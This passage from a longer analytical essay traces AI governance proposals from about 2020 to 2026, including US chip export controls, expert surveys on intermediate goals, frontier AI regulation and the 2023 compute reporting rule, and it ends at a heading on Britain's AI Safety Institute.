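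"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" ends with ten recommendations. For example, developers should run red teaming exercises, in which people deliberately look for ways to misuse or break a system. They should also try out rewards for finding bias or safety flaws, and share more information about accidents. Every recommendation specifies who should act, but most are addressed to developers. Only the last is specifically for government, and it is that public funding bodies pay for more computing power for academics, so that they can test companies' claims. None of the ten cites a legal power. The first is for "a coalition of stakeholders" to set up a task force on ways to audit AI systems, which would have immediately produced only more research.

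Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. This could have made it easier for the Bureau of Industry and Security to decide how to count computational operations when it drafted its reporting rule in 2024. The report also called for sharing information about accidents. American state laws on incident reporting now contain a similar idea, though lawmakers did not necessarily take it from the report.

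Muehlhauser included both proposals in his 2020 list of helpful work. He added in a footnote that each item had presumably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and that there was usually some doubt about whether its effect was positive.

### Proposals for governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments track what AI systems can do and how they affect society, as governments already track inflation and road traffic. They pointed to a 2019 study by the US standards agency, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A single study goes out of date because companies keep updating their systems, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous measurement.

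They also hoped to warn governments early about new capabilities by tracking where companies used the most computing power, which is a good guide to how capable systems such as language models will be.

Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to study products on sale and published research, with no more access to a company's internal information than an ordinary customer has, and did not ask for a duty to report. This made the proposal cheap and hard to object to, but governments would have learned little from it about models that companies had not yet released. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed, so it calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, as well as protection for whistleblowers. It also notes that many current tests miss important capabilities,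 so officials would not learn everything they need to know from mandatory reports alone.

Whittlestone and Clark's paper offers eight pilot projects, such as recording cases of harm from AI across a country or tracking who controls the supply of talent, data and computing power, and matches each to a policy problem. It does not choose an agency or set a budget, so it needed more work to become a draft. The cheapest version would give extra money to existing teams, and the most ambitious would create a new department. Whittlestone and Clark planned to talk to policymakers before making more detailed recommendations, because the right design would depend on the government concerned. They particularly feared that a government would set up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions. Waiting for those talks was sensible, but an official who liked the idea in 2021 still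 had to work out who would do it.

Future Proof, a British report published the same year, included a proposal that was much simpler to carry out. The report recommended that the government keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, and encourage other countries to do the same. The government could adopt this policy without a new law because it controls its own weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States declared that they would maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so the declaration is poor evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

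The Future of Life Institute had a different advantage in Brussels, where lawmakers were already working on a bill. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 placed most of its duties on systems intended for particular high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. A general-purpose system has no single intended use, so its developer might have escaped most of those duties. The institute campaigned for the law to cover such systems.

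In November 2021 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added an article on general-purpose AI that largely exempted it. By December 2022 the member states had agreed on a text that would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and leave the Commission to work out how. This was close to what the institute wanted, but many companies and other campaigners were also lobbying, and we can't tell from the drafts how much any one of them contributed. Still, the campaign illustrates how little drafting an outside group may need to do if it can attach its idea to a bill already under negotiation.

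### From a chip proposal to export controls

CSET produced the most detailed proposal of the period. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) recommended that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to the machines, materials and software needed to make advanced chips. Only a few countries supplied these. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, made the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon.

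Khan compared the options an official would have. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. A ban on equipment for chips of 45 nanometres and below would have covered a Chinese market worth a projected $9.6 billion in 2021, while a ban starting at 16 nanometres would have covered only $1.1 billion. The narrower ban would therefore have cost foreign suppliers much less, but it would also have let China keep building factories for more advanced chips than the broader ban allowed. Khan estimated that the best chips outside a 16-nanometre ban would be five times as costly to use as the newest ones, compared with 25 times for a 45-nanometre ban.

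The brief also included a fallback. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other kinds of chipmaking machines. Khan wanted officials to refuse licences to any Chinese chip factory by default, because judging each application separately, as they did then, usually ended in approval. A lawyer would still have had to write the regulation, but the brief answered many of the questions that would come up in drafting it.

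The plan was meant to keep China dependent on imported chips. The allies could then withhold chips for dangerous uses, such as designing nuclear weapons or building military AI, but keep selling them for peaceful ones. Khan also warned against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods, since Chinese customers would buy from those countries instead.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), they took the form of an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. This binding policy already had an agency, a legal power and exact thresholds.

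CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains how the rule worked. A chip needed a licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the rule covered the chips that companies link together to train large AI models but not a fast chip for a games console. Officials would refuse licences by default. The rule also applied to foreign companies whose products depended on American technology.

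Some of this resembles Khan's plan, including the presumption of refusal and the restrictions on equipment for chips of about 16 nanometres and below. The rule was much harsher on sales of the chips themselves. Khan wanted to allow civilian sales, but the rule barred sales of the most powerful chips to everyone in China, even an American company running a data centre there. CSIS attributes this broader ban to the failure of a narrower one. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept obtaining them through shell companies. The Biden administration concluded that it could not separate military buyers from civilian ones. It also acted without waiting for allies to adopt matching controls.

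### What the record says about influence

The resemblance led some critics to credit the movement with the policy. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the decision. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said the controls showed every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links them more loosely to supporters of compute governance, who want to govern AI by controlling the computing power it needs.

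People from CSET were well placed in the government. Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022 and soon began hearing from White House officials. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Estevez recalls a breakfast with Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, and several former officials credit Chhabra's skill and determination with making the policy happen. The article also reports that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did.

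Other accounts mainly credit Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called him an architect of the controls. Three weeks before the announcement, Sullivan said that America should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips. He said it should keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*.

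The evidence shows only that CSET had published a closely related plan and that its former staff held relevant posts when the government acted. Contact between officials does not show who chose the terms of the rule, and the rule differs from Khan's plan, which is evidence against the claim that CSET directed it. Sullivan's stated aim was to outcompete China, which is a different goal from reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

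### A policy with no agreed effect on AI risk

A week after the announcement, the effective altruist poppinfresh (2022) asked in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* how the controls would affect the risk of human extinction. poppinfresh did not know whether they would set Chinese AI back by years or by decades, and thought they might even lead China to build a powerful industry of its own. The effect on the risk of war was just as hard to judge. Countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting, but if war is most likely when one power overtakes another, the controls might keep the peace by delaying that moment. poppinfresh concluded that if the controls did make conflict more likely, their net effect on extinction risk was "unclear".

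Readers disagreed about most of this. One, posting as aogara, thought the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years, which would help because the leading American developers took extinction risk more seriously. But aogara also thought that war would become more likely and that America would lose the ability to demand safety standards in return for chips. Khan's plan had tried to preserve that leverage. Another reader, ofer, asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less about the danger than the American one, and pointed to principles on long-term AI risk that a Beijing research institute had published in 2019. Geoffrey Miller thought the controls would signal to China that it was in an arms race and encourage it to invest more.

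Wei Dai admired the policy's design, which seemed to put the most pressure on Chinese AI and chipmaking while limiting damage to the wider economy, but could not answer the questions about risk.

People outside the movement also debated the export controls. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) thought the government had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the rule, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a later forum essay, includes a note, added after a commenter raised several objections, conceding that export controls probably would matter.

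The export controls kept changing. The Biden administration repeatedly tightened them, and its final version would have required licences for AI chips sent to all but 18 close allies. President Trump's administration withdrew the most burdensome rules but had not replaced them with a clear and consistent policy by December 2025, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). In April 2026, Congress was considering stricter enforcement. An expert comment that month in WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

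### Four different shortages

The table compares the main proposals. The last column is a rough judgement of how safely someone worried about transformative AI could have supported each one.

| Proposal | Actor named | Legal power | Draft text | Confidence that the effect is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI firms | Voluntary contract | Payment formula, but no contract | Fairly high |
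| Verifiable claims | Mostly AI developers | None | Ten short recommendations | Fairly high |
| Government monitoring | Governments, but no agency | None | Eight pilot projects | Fairly high |
| AI kept out of nuclear command | British government | Control of its own weapons | One recommendation | High |
| General-purpose AI in the EU law | EU lawmakers | A bill under negotiation | Yes | Moderate |
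| Khan's chip plan | The United States and named allies | Export control law | Detailed options, but no regulation | Low |
| US controls of October 2022 | Commerce Department | Export control law | Binding regulation | Low |

The field had plenty of ideas. Perry and Uuk listed a page of them in 2019, and several of the later proposals were worth developing.

Detailed drafts were much scarcer. Only the European amendments and the American export controls got as far as legal text, and officials wrote both. Demand from officials probably explains this better than doubts about whether a policy would do good or harm. If those doubts were the full explanation, the field would have drafted its safest policies first. Instead, its most detailed plan dealt with chips, where the effect on AI risk was especially doubtful, while the proposal for monitoring stopped at a list of pilot projects. For chips,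 Washington already had an office that licensed exports and many people worried about China, whereas Whittlestone and Clark still had to find an agency that wanted their measurements. A few lawyers and former civil servants could have eased this shortage of drafts in 2021 without settling any deep question about the future of AI.

People can still disagree about the effects of a detailed draft. Miller and aogara discussed the same published rule, with the same thresholds, but emphasised opposite effects on the race between the two countries. More drafting would not have resolved their disagreement, although evidence about how China responded might have.

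Specialists can agree about a policy without being confident that it would help. If they had all shared poppinfresh's view that the effect of the export controls was unclear, the field would have had no reason to spend money promoting the controls. An adviser can also be confident in a policy that most colleagues oppose. The White House was confident enough to act in October 2022 because it judged the controls by their effect on America's lead over China. An official concerned mainly with the risk from transformative AI could read the same finished regulation but had far less reason to be confident in it.

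## How far did specialists agree on what to aim for?

In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a survey on what the field should aim for. They asked a much larger group than the handful of people who took part in the forum argument over chip controls. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, which Aird and Räuker presented as a response to Muehlhauser's complaint about the lack of strategic clarity.

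For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked them to rate 53 intermediate goals and suggest any others worth adding. It also asked about their overall plans for a good outcome, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI.

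At first, readers had to request access to a folder of survey results and follow the authors' rules on sharing them. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules, as he explained in a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). He had already described the main findings, but not the average scores for individual goals, in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Hilton had complained in 2021 that too little of this work was public, and the survey only partly changed that.

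### What respondents liked and disliked

For each goal, respondents imagined that Open Philanthropy would spend $5 million a year on it for at least five years. They rated how excited or worried this would make them on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They also estimated how likely it was that further research or debate would change their answer, so Aird and Räuker could distinguish disagreement about a goal from uncertainty about it.

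Aird named five goals from the most popular group:

- better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world
- wider belief within leading AI companies in democracies that AGI poses massive risks
- more American or British government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination between the leading companies in democracies
- a lower risk of conflict between great powers

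Monitoring large clusters is close to the goal behind the American reporting rule of 2024. Aird had noticed the same enthusiasm for computing power at a closed meeting of fairly senior AI strategists a month before the export controls of October 2022, so the interest was not just a reaction to them.

The top 15 or so goals also included more government spending on AI safety research, a better database of AI accidents, more cautious publication of AI research, and greater liability for companies whose products cause harm. Respondents disliked increasing American or British spending on AI research in general. Aird said most of the other unpopular goals would either speed up AI or have little to do with extreme risks.

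These ratings suggest some progress since 2017, when Flynn listed liability and government research spending among the questions the field could not yet answer. Five years later, specialists leaned towards more liability, and they favoured spending on safety but not on AI in general. They had not settled Flynn's specific question about liability, which was whether it should be strict.

Respondents could also write in their own goals. Several suggested setting up independent organisations to audit AI companies or their models. Others wanted to slow progress in AI capabilities, help policymakers make good decisions, or run exercises to explore how AI might develop. Aird noticed that these suggestions were typically vaguer than the goals on his list. Apart from the audits, they were closer to general aims than to a policy an official could draft.

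### How much they disagreed

The ratings clustered loosely. Aird put their standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, at about 1.3 points. It would have been 2 if everyone had picked one of the seven answers at random, and 3 if half had chosen −3 and half +3.

If the ratings followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would have given a negative rating to a goal with an average of +1 and that spread. For a goal with an average of 0 and the same spread, about 35% would have been in favour, 35% against and 30% neutral. Open Philanthropy could reasonably fund the first goal despite some opposition, but would need much better evidence before funding the second.

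Aird said some goals were very divisive or uncertain, but he did not name them. On average, respondents placed themselves near the middle of the scale for how firmly they held their views. Many might therefore have changed their ratings after hearing a good argument, but Aird and Räuker did not bring them together to test this.

A second round of the 2022 survey could have shown which disagreements came from poor information and which persisted after respondents had heard the other side. Delphi studies are designed for this, since experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used two rounds to study tensions over AI governance among European policymakers, researchers and NGOs.

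### What the ratings could not settle

Aird and Räuker chose whom to invite, so the results describe a particular group rather than everyone who knew about AI policy. The survey covered that group well. Aird roughly estimated that only about 100 people worked professionally on AI governance because of existential risk, and about as many people answered the survey. However, some respondents had other jobs, and the 122 people who did not reply may have had different views.

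The choice of goals also affected the results. Aird and Räuker left out most ideas they thought were bad, which probably made the field look more supportive of its options than it was. But they also left out field-building and most forecasting, partly because they thought some of these goals were too obviously useful to need a survey. Including them would probably have shown more agreement.

Respondents were judging what Open Philanthropy would do with the money, and Aird thought they trusted it to spend carefully. They might have worried if a less careful organisation had pursued the same goal. Aird said everything on the list had significant plausible risks, so a positive rating meant people expected more good than harm.

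Because the survey asked about money, it was also an imperfect guide to careers. A goal might need $5 million a year but have few jobs for newcomers, or it might need skilled people more than grants. Aird recommended that people narrow their choice to roughly the 25 best goals, then choose among those mainly by how well the work suited them. On that advice, whether a goal ranked fourth or fifteenth should rarely decide anyone's career.

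A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to using a survey at all, because they thought finding valuable goals required careful reasoning backwards from the desired outcome, not a count of opinions. This is a fair criticism of treating the ranking as proof that a goal is good. But Open Philanthropy also needed to know whether and where its advisers disagreed, and asking them was a sensible way to find out.

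### Different plans behind the same goal

Aird and Räuker called a person's overall plan for managing transformative AI a theory of victory. Aird described five that attracted considerable support:

- **An international regime** sets limits on dangerous AI, checks that countries obey them, and enforces them, much as several treaties and agencies do for nuclear weapons.
- **The United States and its allies** use their influence to prevent unsafe development, for example through export controls.
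- **Leading companies** put safety first, coordinate with one another, and press for their best practices to become standards and then law.
- **One developer** builds a safe system just powerful enough to reduce the danger, perhaps by helping with safety research or with negotiating a treaty.
- **Many partial safeguards** overlap, and institutions adapt each year without following a single plan.

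A goal can serve more than one of these plans. Both a treaty and an American-led effort to control AI chips would need some way to find large stocks of them. This may be why so many respondents liked monitoring, since they could support it without agreeing on who would use the information or how.

Other measures help one plan at the expense of another. Aird thought the US export controls were probably good for a US-led plan but probably bad for an international agreement, because they increased tension with China, though he thought they might also help an agreement by giving the US more bargaining power. Making officials more aware of AI risk could undermine a company-led plan if governments rushed to set rules before the companies had worked out good practices.

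Respondents rated each goal without saying which plan it was meant to serve, so two people could both rate monitoring +2 and still oppose each other's bills.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher with a background in international law, examined the beliefs behind such disagreements more closely. In his project on strategic perspectives in long-term AI governance, he named 14 positions and left space for any he had missed. They range from doing more research before acting to preventing anyone from ever building transformative AI. He compared them partly by how optimistic their holders were about the technical problem and about governments' ability to respond.

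These beliefs affect how someone would design and use a duty to report large training runs. Someone who holds what Maas calls the exploratory view thinks the field knows too little to act safely, and might want the reports only for research. A supporter of the anticipatory view wants rules written now for transformative AI, and might add safety requirements for training runs above the highest threshold. Someone with the adaptation-enabling view worries about locking in a bad rule, and would probably make the threshold easy for the agency to change. A supporter of containment wants to delay or prevent transformative AI, and would use the reports to help enforce a ban.

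Maas's own preferences depended on how soon he expected transformative AI to arrive and how likely he thought it was that it could be made safe. He generally favoured a mixture of approaches, especially those that produced information or kept options open. If transformative AI was extremely close and there was a reasonable chance of making it safe, he would switch to rules written specifically for it and to preparing for a decisive technical test. If there was almost no chance of making it safe, he would switch to containment. Two people with the same values could therefore support opposite laws because their forecasts differed.

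Forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive were very uncertain. Aird reported that specialists he and a colleague surveyed gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by roughly 2042. His own estimate was 2040, but he would not have been shocked if it took five years or 120. A legislator who expected it in five years would have had little reason to negotiate a treaty that might take ten, while one who expected it in 30 could have passed a modest law and improved it later.

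Maas also questioned whether everyone needed to agree. He distinguished strategic clarity, which requires a well-founded account of what to do, from consensus, which requires nearly everyone to share it. He thought the field might manage with several clear but competing plans if they did not seriously interfere with one another. That would be enough for research grants, but interference is harder to avoid in government, since one country cannot easily impose a strict technology embargo on a rival while asking it to join a shared inspection system.

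Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the policies a person should pursue depend greatly on how that person thinks the world can get through the transition to powerful AI.

### Was it easier to agree about companies?

Researchers at GovAI found far stronger agreement when they asked about the practices of companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts at AI developers, universities and civil society groups 50 statements about what such companies should do, and 51 responded.

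*New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that a majority of respondents supported every listed practice except one. About 98% of respondents, all but one person, somewhat or strongly agreed with each of five practices: assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit it, restricting unsafe uses, and red teaming.

The two surveys asked different things, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that company practices were less controversial than government action. A person can agree that companies should test their models without wanting a foundation to spend $25 million on it. Rethink Priorities had also finished collecting answers around the time of ChatGPT's release, and AI risk became a much more prominent subject before the GovAI researchers published their results in May 2023.

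The Rethink Priorities results give a fairer comparison because the same people rated both kinds of goal on the same scale. Government spending on chip security was in the top group, alongside better coordination between companies, so goals for governments did not always do worse. Respondents seem to have supported checks and safeguards, whoever carried them out, more readily than measures that would speed up AI or change which country led.

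The GovAI statements also did not settle the hardest decisions. Nearly everyone wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, but a company would still have to decide which result should stop a release, and a government would have to decide whether to overrule the company. Two experts could agree with the same statement even if one thought a failed test should lead to a warning label and the other thought it should lead to a ban. The list was still useful to officials, because an agency could require a named test much more easily than it could require companies to be responsible. Schuett and colleagues hoped their list would help people develop standards and regulations.

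### The claim of very little consensus

Muehlhauser's 2021 claim was too strong for late 2022, at least as a description of the wider group. On average, specialists favoured several goals, even though they could see how each might go wrong. Aird called this a "mandate to go ahead" for people who had a sensible plan and had checked it with a few others. He thought that over the previous couple of years the field had slightly overemphasised how hard it was to know what to do, and that some people had wrongly concluded there was nothing to do.

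The two findings can be reconciled. Muehlhauser was describing long discussions with veterans, who would have had time to discover that they supported the same goal for incompatible reasons. A respondent could rate "better coordination" in a few seconds without discovering this. The average rating can also be positive even if a determined minority expects harm. Muehlhauser's claim still fits the choice between overall plans, since Aird's impression was that some people considered the plans others favoured hopeless or reckless.

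More recent writing suggests the difficulty has lasted. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh finds near-term AI policy confusing apart from two recommendations, because some proposals that look excellent at first fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

The survey could not show whether people agreed about particular laws, because none of the 53 goals was a draft law. In his 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Aird said his team was building a single database of concrete ideas that the US government might carry out within five to ten years. He found it odd that nobody had done this before, and said the field was so small that no one had got round to it.

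## What was ready when governments asked for proposals in 2023?

Since 2017, career advisers had told people to prepare for a time when governments would suddenly want help with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Within months, a U.S. Commerce Department agency invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and the White House science office asked for suggestions for a national AI strategy. *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, the Federation of American Scientists' reply, first proposed a risk assessment before the release of any frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* records three briefings for senators that summer, ending with the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted only to AI.

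This demand put the advice to prepare and wait to the test.

### Few contacts and no bill text

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had lived in Washington for 14 years, knew many people who worried about AI risk and was broadly sympathetic to them. In a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he found it strange how little they knew about the politicians working on AI. His friends thought humanity might die out but had not heard of Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI policy. When Klein asked his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose proposals in Congress he liked best, Wiblin said he wasn't following the American debate closely enough to know.

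Klein complained more about missing relationships than about missing ideas. Wiblin had suggested that people might keep ambitious proposals in a drawer until a crisis made them popular. Klein wanted "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer", so that critics could test them and legislators could find them. He also thought legislators would use an idea only if they knew and trusted the person it came from. He said that about seven people in Congress end up mattering on any subject, and that advocates should find out who those seven listen to. He thought policymakers were relying too much on the heads of the companies building AI.

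He did not accept that the field was too small to do this. He recalled a cryptocurrency group in Washington with perhaps six or a dozen staff. When Congress fought over crypto, the group suddenly became important because it had spent years getting to know people there. If he was right, a few small offices near Congress might have achieved more by 2023 than many people preparing for senior posts.

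Wiblin said that until recently most people had expected mainstream politics to take no significant interest in AI risk, which he now considered "a massive blunder". The career advisers Flynn and Brundage don't fit this description well, since both had recommended government jobs in 2017, but it may explain why so many others ignored them. Klein suspected that people simply enjoyed being in San Francisco, close to the technology.

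Klein did praise CSET. He believed that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had chosen to announce his plans for AI legislation there, and he took this as a sign that effective altruist money had been well spent. 80,000 Hours found afterwards that Schumer had spoken at CSIS, a think tank with a similar name.

Akash Wasil had just tried to make the kind of contacts Klein wanted. He worked with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, on its reply to the Commerce Department. In May and June 2023, he went to Washington and emailed congressional offices. He had little policy experience, but he got 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with junior and mid-level staff. According to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, most of the staffers had no fixed opinion about extinction risk and were eager for someone to explain the basics. About a tenth of the offices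 were thinking of introducing a bill or helping with someone else's.

Wasil was proposing a licensing system for the most powerful AI models. "Lots of people asked me if I had draft legislation," he said. Staffers wanted to see a short version written like a bill, but he didn't have one. He did have a reply to the Commerce Department, which ran to more than 20 pages and which he later thought was much too long. He concluded that people take a visitor more seriously if the visitor brings a draft, and he went on to help a new group, the Center for AI Policy, write one.

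Before his trip, Wasil had asked between 10 and 20 people in AI governance for advice. Most people he spoke to in the field had never met congressional staff. Several encouraged him, many were unsure, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. Rumours later spread that he had acted without consulting anyone. When Congress most wanted to listen, the old warning that one careless person could do lasting damage was still discouraging people from talking to it.

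The meetings show that staffers were curious, but not that they were about to act. A commenter who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018 pointed out that committee chairs control most legislation and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit, and thought staffers were good at pretending to listen. Wasil agreed about the committees. He counted only about four people he had met who both cared a lot about extinction risk and could do much to help a bill.

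### Twelve ideas and a framework for regulation

Luke Muehlhauser had already published a list by then. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, wrote on 17 April that many people had been asking him for policy ideas since the recent advances in AI. His suggestions fall into four groups:

- For computing power, the government should require security features on advanced chips, track those chips and license large clusters of them, and create ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly.
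- For frontier models, it should control exports, require a licence for development, demand strict information security, and require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor.
- For research, it should fund specific kinds of safety work and better defences against theft.
- For companies, it should allow them to cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, make them report certain AI incidents, and clarify their liability for harm.

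Several of these resemble goals that did well in the 2022 survey, which Muehlhauser linked to. He said none of the ideas originated with him.

This was a large change from 2021, when he had found it hard to name goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. But he had also lowered the standard to ideas that he tentatively expected to help on average, and he warned that any of them might do more harm than good. He spoke only for himself, gave little of his reasoning, and said the post shouldn't convince anyone.

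Such judgements could change quickly. In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured government funding for chip factories and AI research, but that he now weakly expected it to do harm because it would probably bring transformative AI sooner. Congress had passed a major law to subsidise chip factories in August 2022. An official who followed his earlier view would have helped to pass a law that Muehlhauser soon came to think was probably a mistake.

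As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately, though experts had started drafting details for most of them. His licensing idea, for instance, did not specify which agency would issue the licences or under what law. The list was at least publicly available, and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reposted it that same month for readers of an economics blog.

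Commenters on Wasil's account disagreed about why proposals had appeared when they did. One said that until recently governance specialists had very few requests to make of governments. Another asked whether the specialists had finally finished the strategy research, and was told that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject respectable and officials had suddenly started asking. Another participant thought the published proposals had not become much more concrete, and that people were mostly sharing ideas they already had. If so, events happened in nearly the reverse of the order Flynn had expected.

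The longer answer was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gave three reasons they are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and a model can spread quickly if someone releases, copies or steals it.

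Regulation would therefore need a process for writing safety standards, a way for regulators to see what companies were developing, and a way to make companies comply. The 24 contributors discussed letting an authority punish violations and requiring a license to release or even develop frontier models. They proposed that companies assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the risks, and repeat the assessment if important new information appeared.

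Many of the contributors, including Leung, Brundage, O'Keefe and Whittlestone, had spent years on the subject. The acknowledgements list Dafoe, Garfinkel, Toner, Clark and Muehlhauser. Two contributors came from the law firm Akin Gump. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which gave the paper technical authority but also meant that companies were helping to design their own regulation.

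Anderljung and colleagues were uncertain about many of their ideas and acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. They suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computation, but left the exact scope to others. The paper was much more developed than Muehlhauser's list, but a congressional aide would still have had to choose an agency, a threshold and a penalty.

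Licensing still reached Congress quickly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework that year. Critics such as the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only the largest companies could cope with licensing, which would protect them from competitors. Jack Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, also opposed it publicly. Klein had expected this objection and thought the politics would be hard, because most people saw AI as a consumer product rather than a weapon. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

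### The American reporting rule

The clearest result was the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Clark (2024) explains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*.

The goal predated Biden's order. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to track computing power in 2021, and specialists had rated the monitoring of large clusters highly in 2022, but neither had identified a law that would let the American government demand the information. Jason Matheny, who had left the White House to lead the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, suggested one six months before the order. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his written testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April, he recommended using the Defense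 Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Matheny's recommendation was for the Defense Department, whereas Biden gave the job to the Commerce Department, but the law and most of the content were the same.

RAND also helped with the drafting. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the reporting rule. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was a hostile source because he considered the order a plan to control speech, but Matheny himself had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed it.

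Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to the Senate. This is weaker evidence than Matheny's April statement because Alstott testified much later. He gave his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. Officials had probably written much of the order by then, and Alstott may have been recommending measures he knew they were considering.

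The people involved had reached their positions partly through institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. Matheny had come to the White House from CSET, and Alstott was a colleague there. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper links him mainly to the chip export controls, so his part in the reporting rule is less clear.

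A newer fellowship had placed more junior people. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2022 with nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By autumn 2023 the fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for several senators leading on AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but his office would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing. Horizon's director said the programme did not pursue particular policies. Politico's examples mostly concern Congress, so they are not evidence that the fellows shaped Biden's order.

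Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the rule's basis, but the wider ideas came back. His administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models in 2026, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order he signed that June only asks companies to let the government test such models up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls even this a notable departure for an administration that had resisted regulating AI, and links it to fears that hackers would use the models to find security flaws. Testing had been on Muehlhauser's list, but these new fears did more than the list to revive it.

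### Britain's AI Safety Institute

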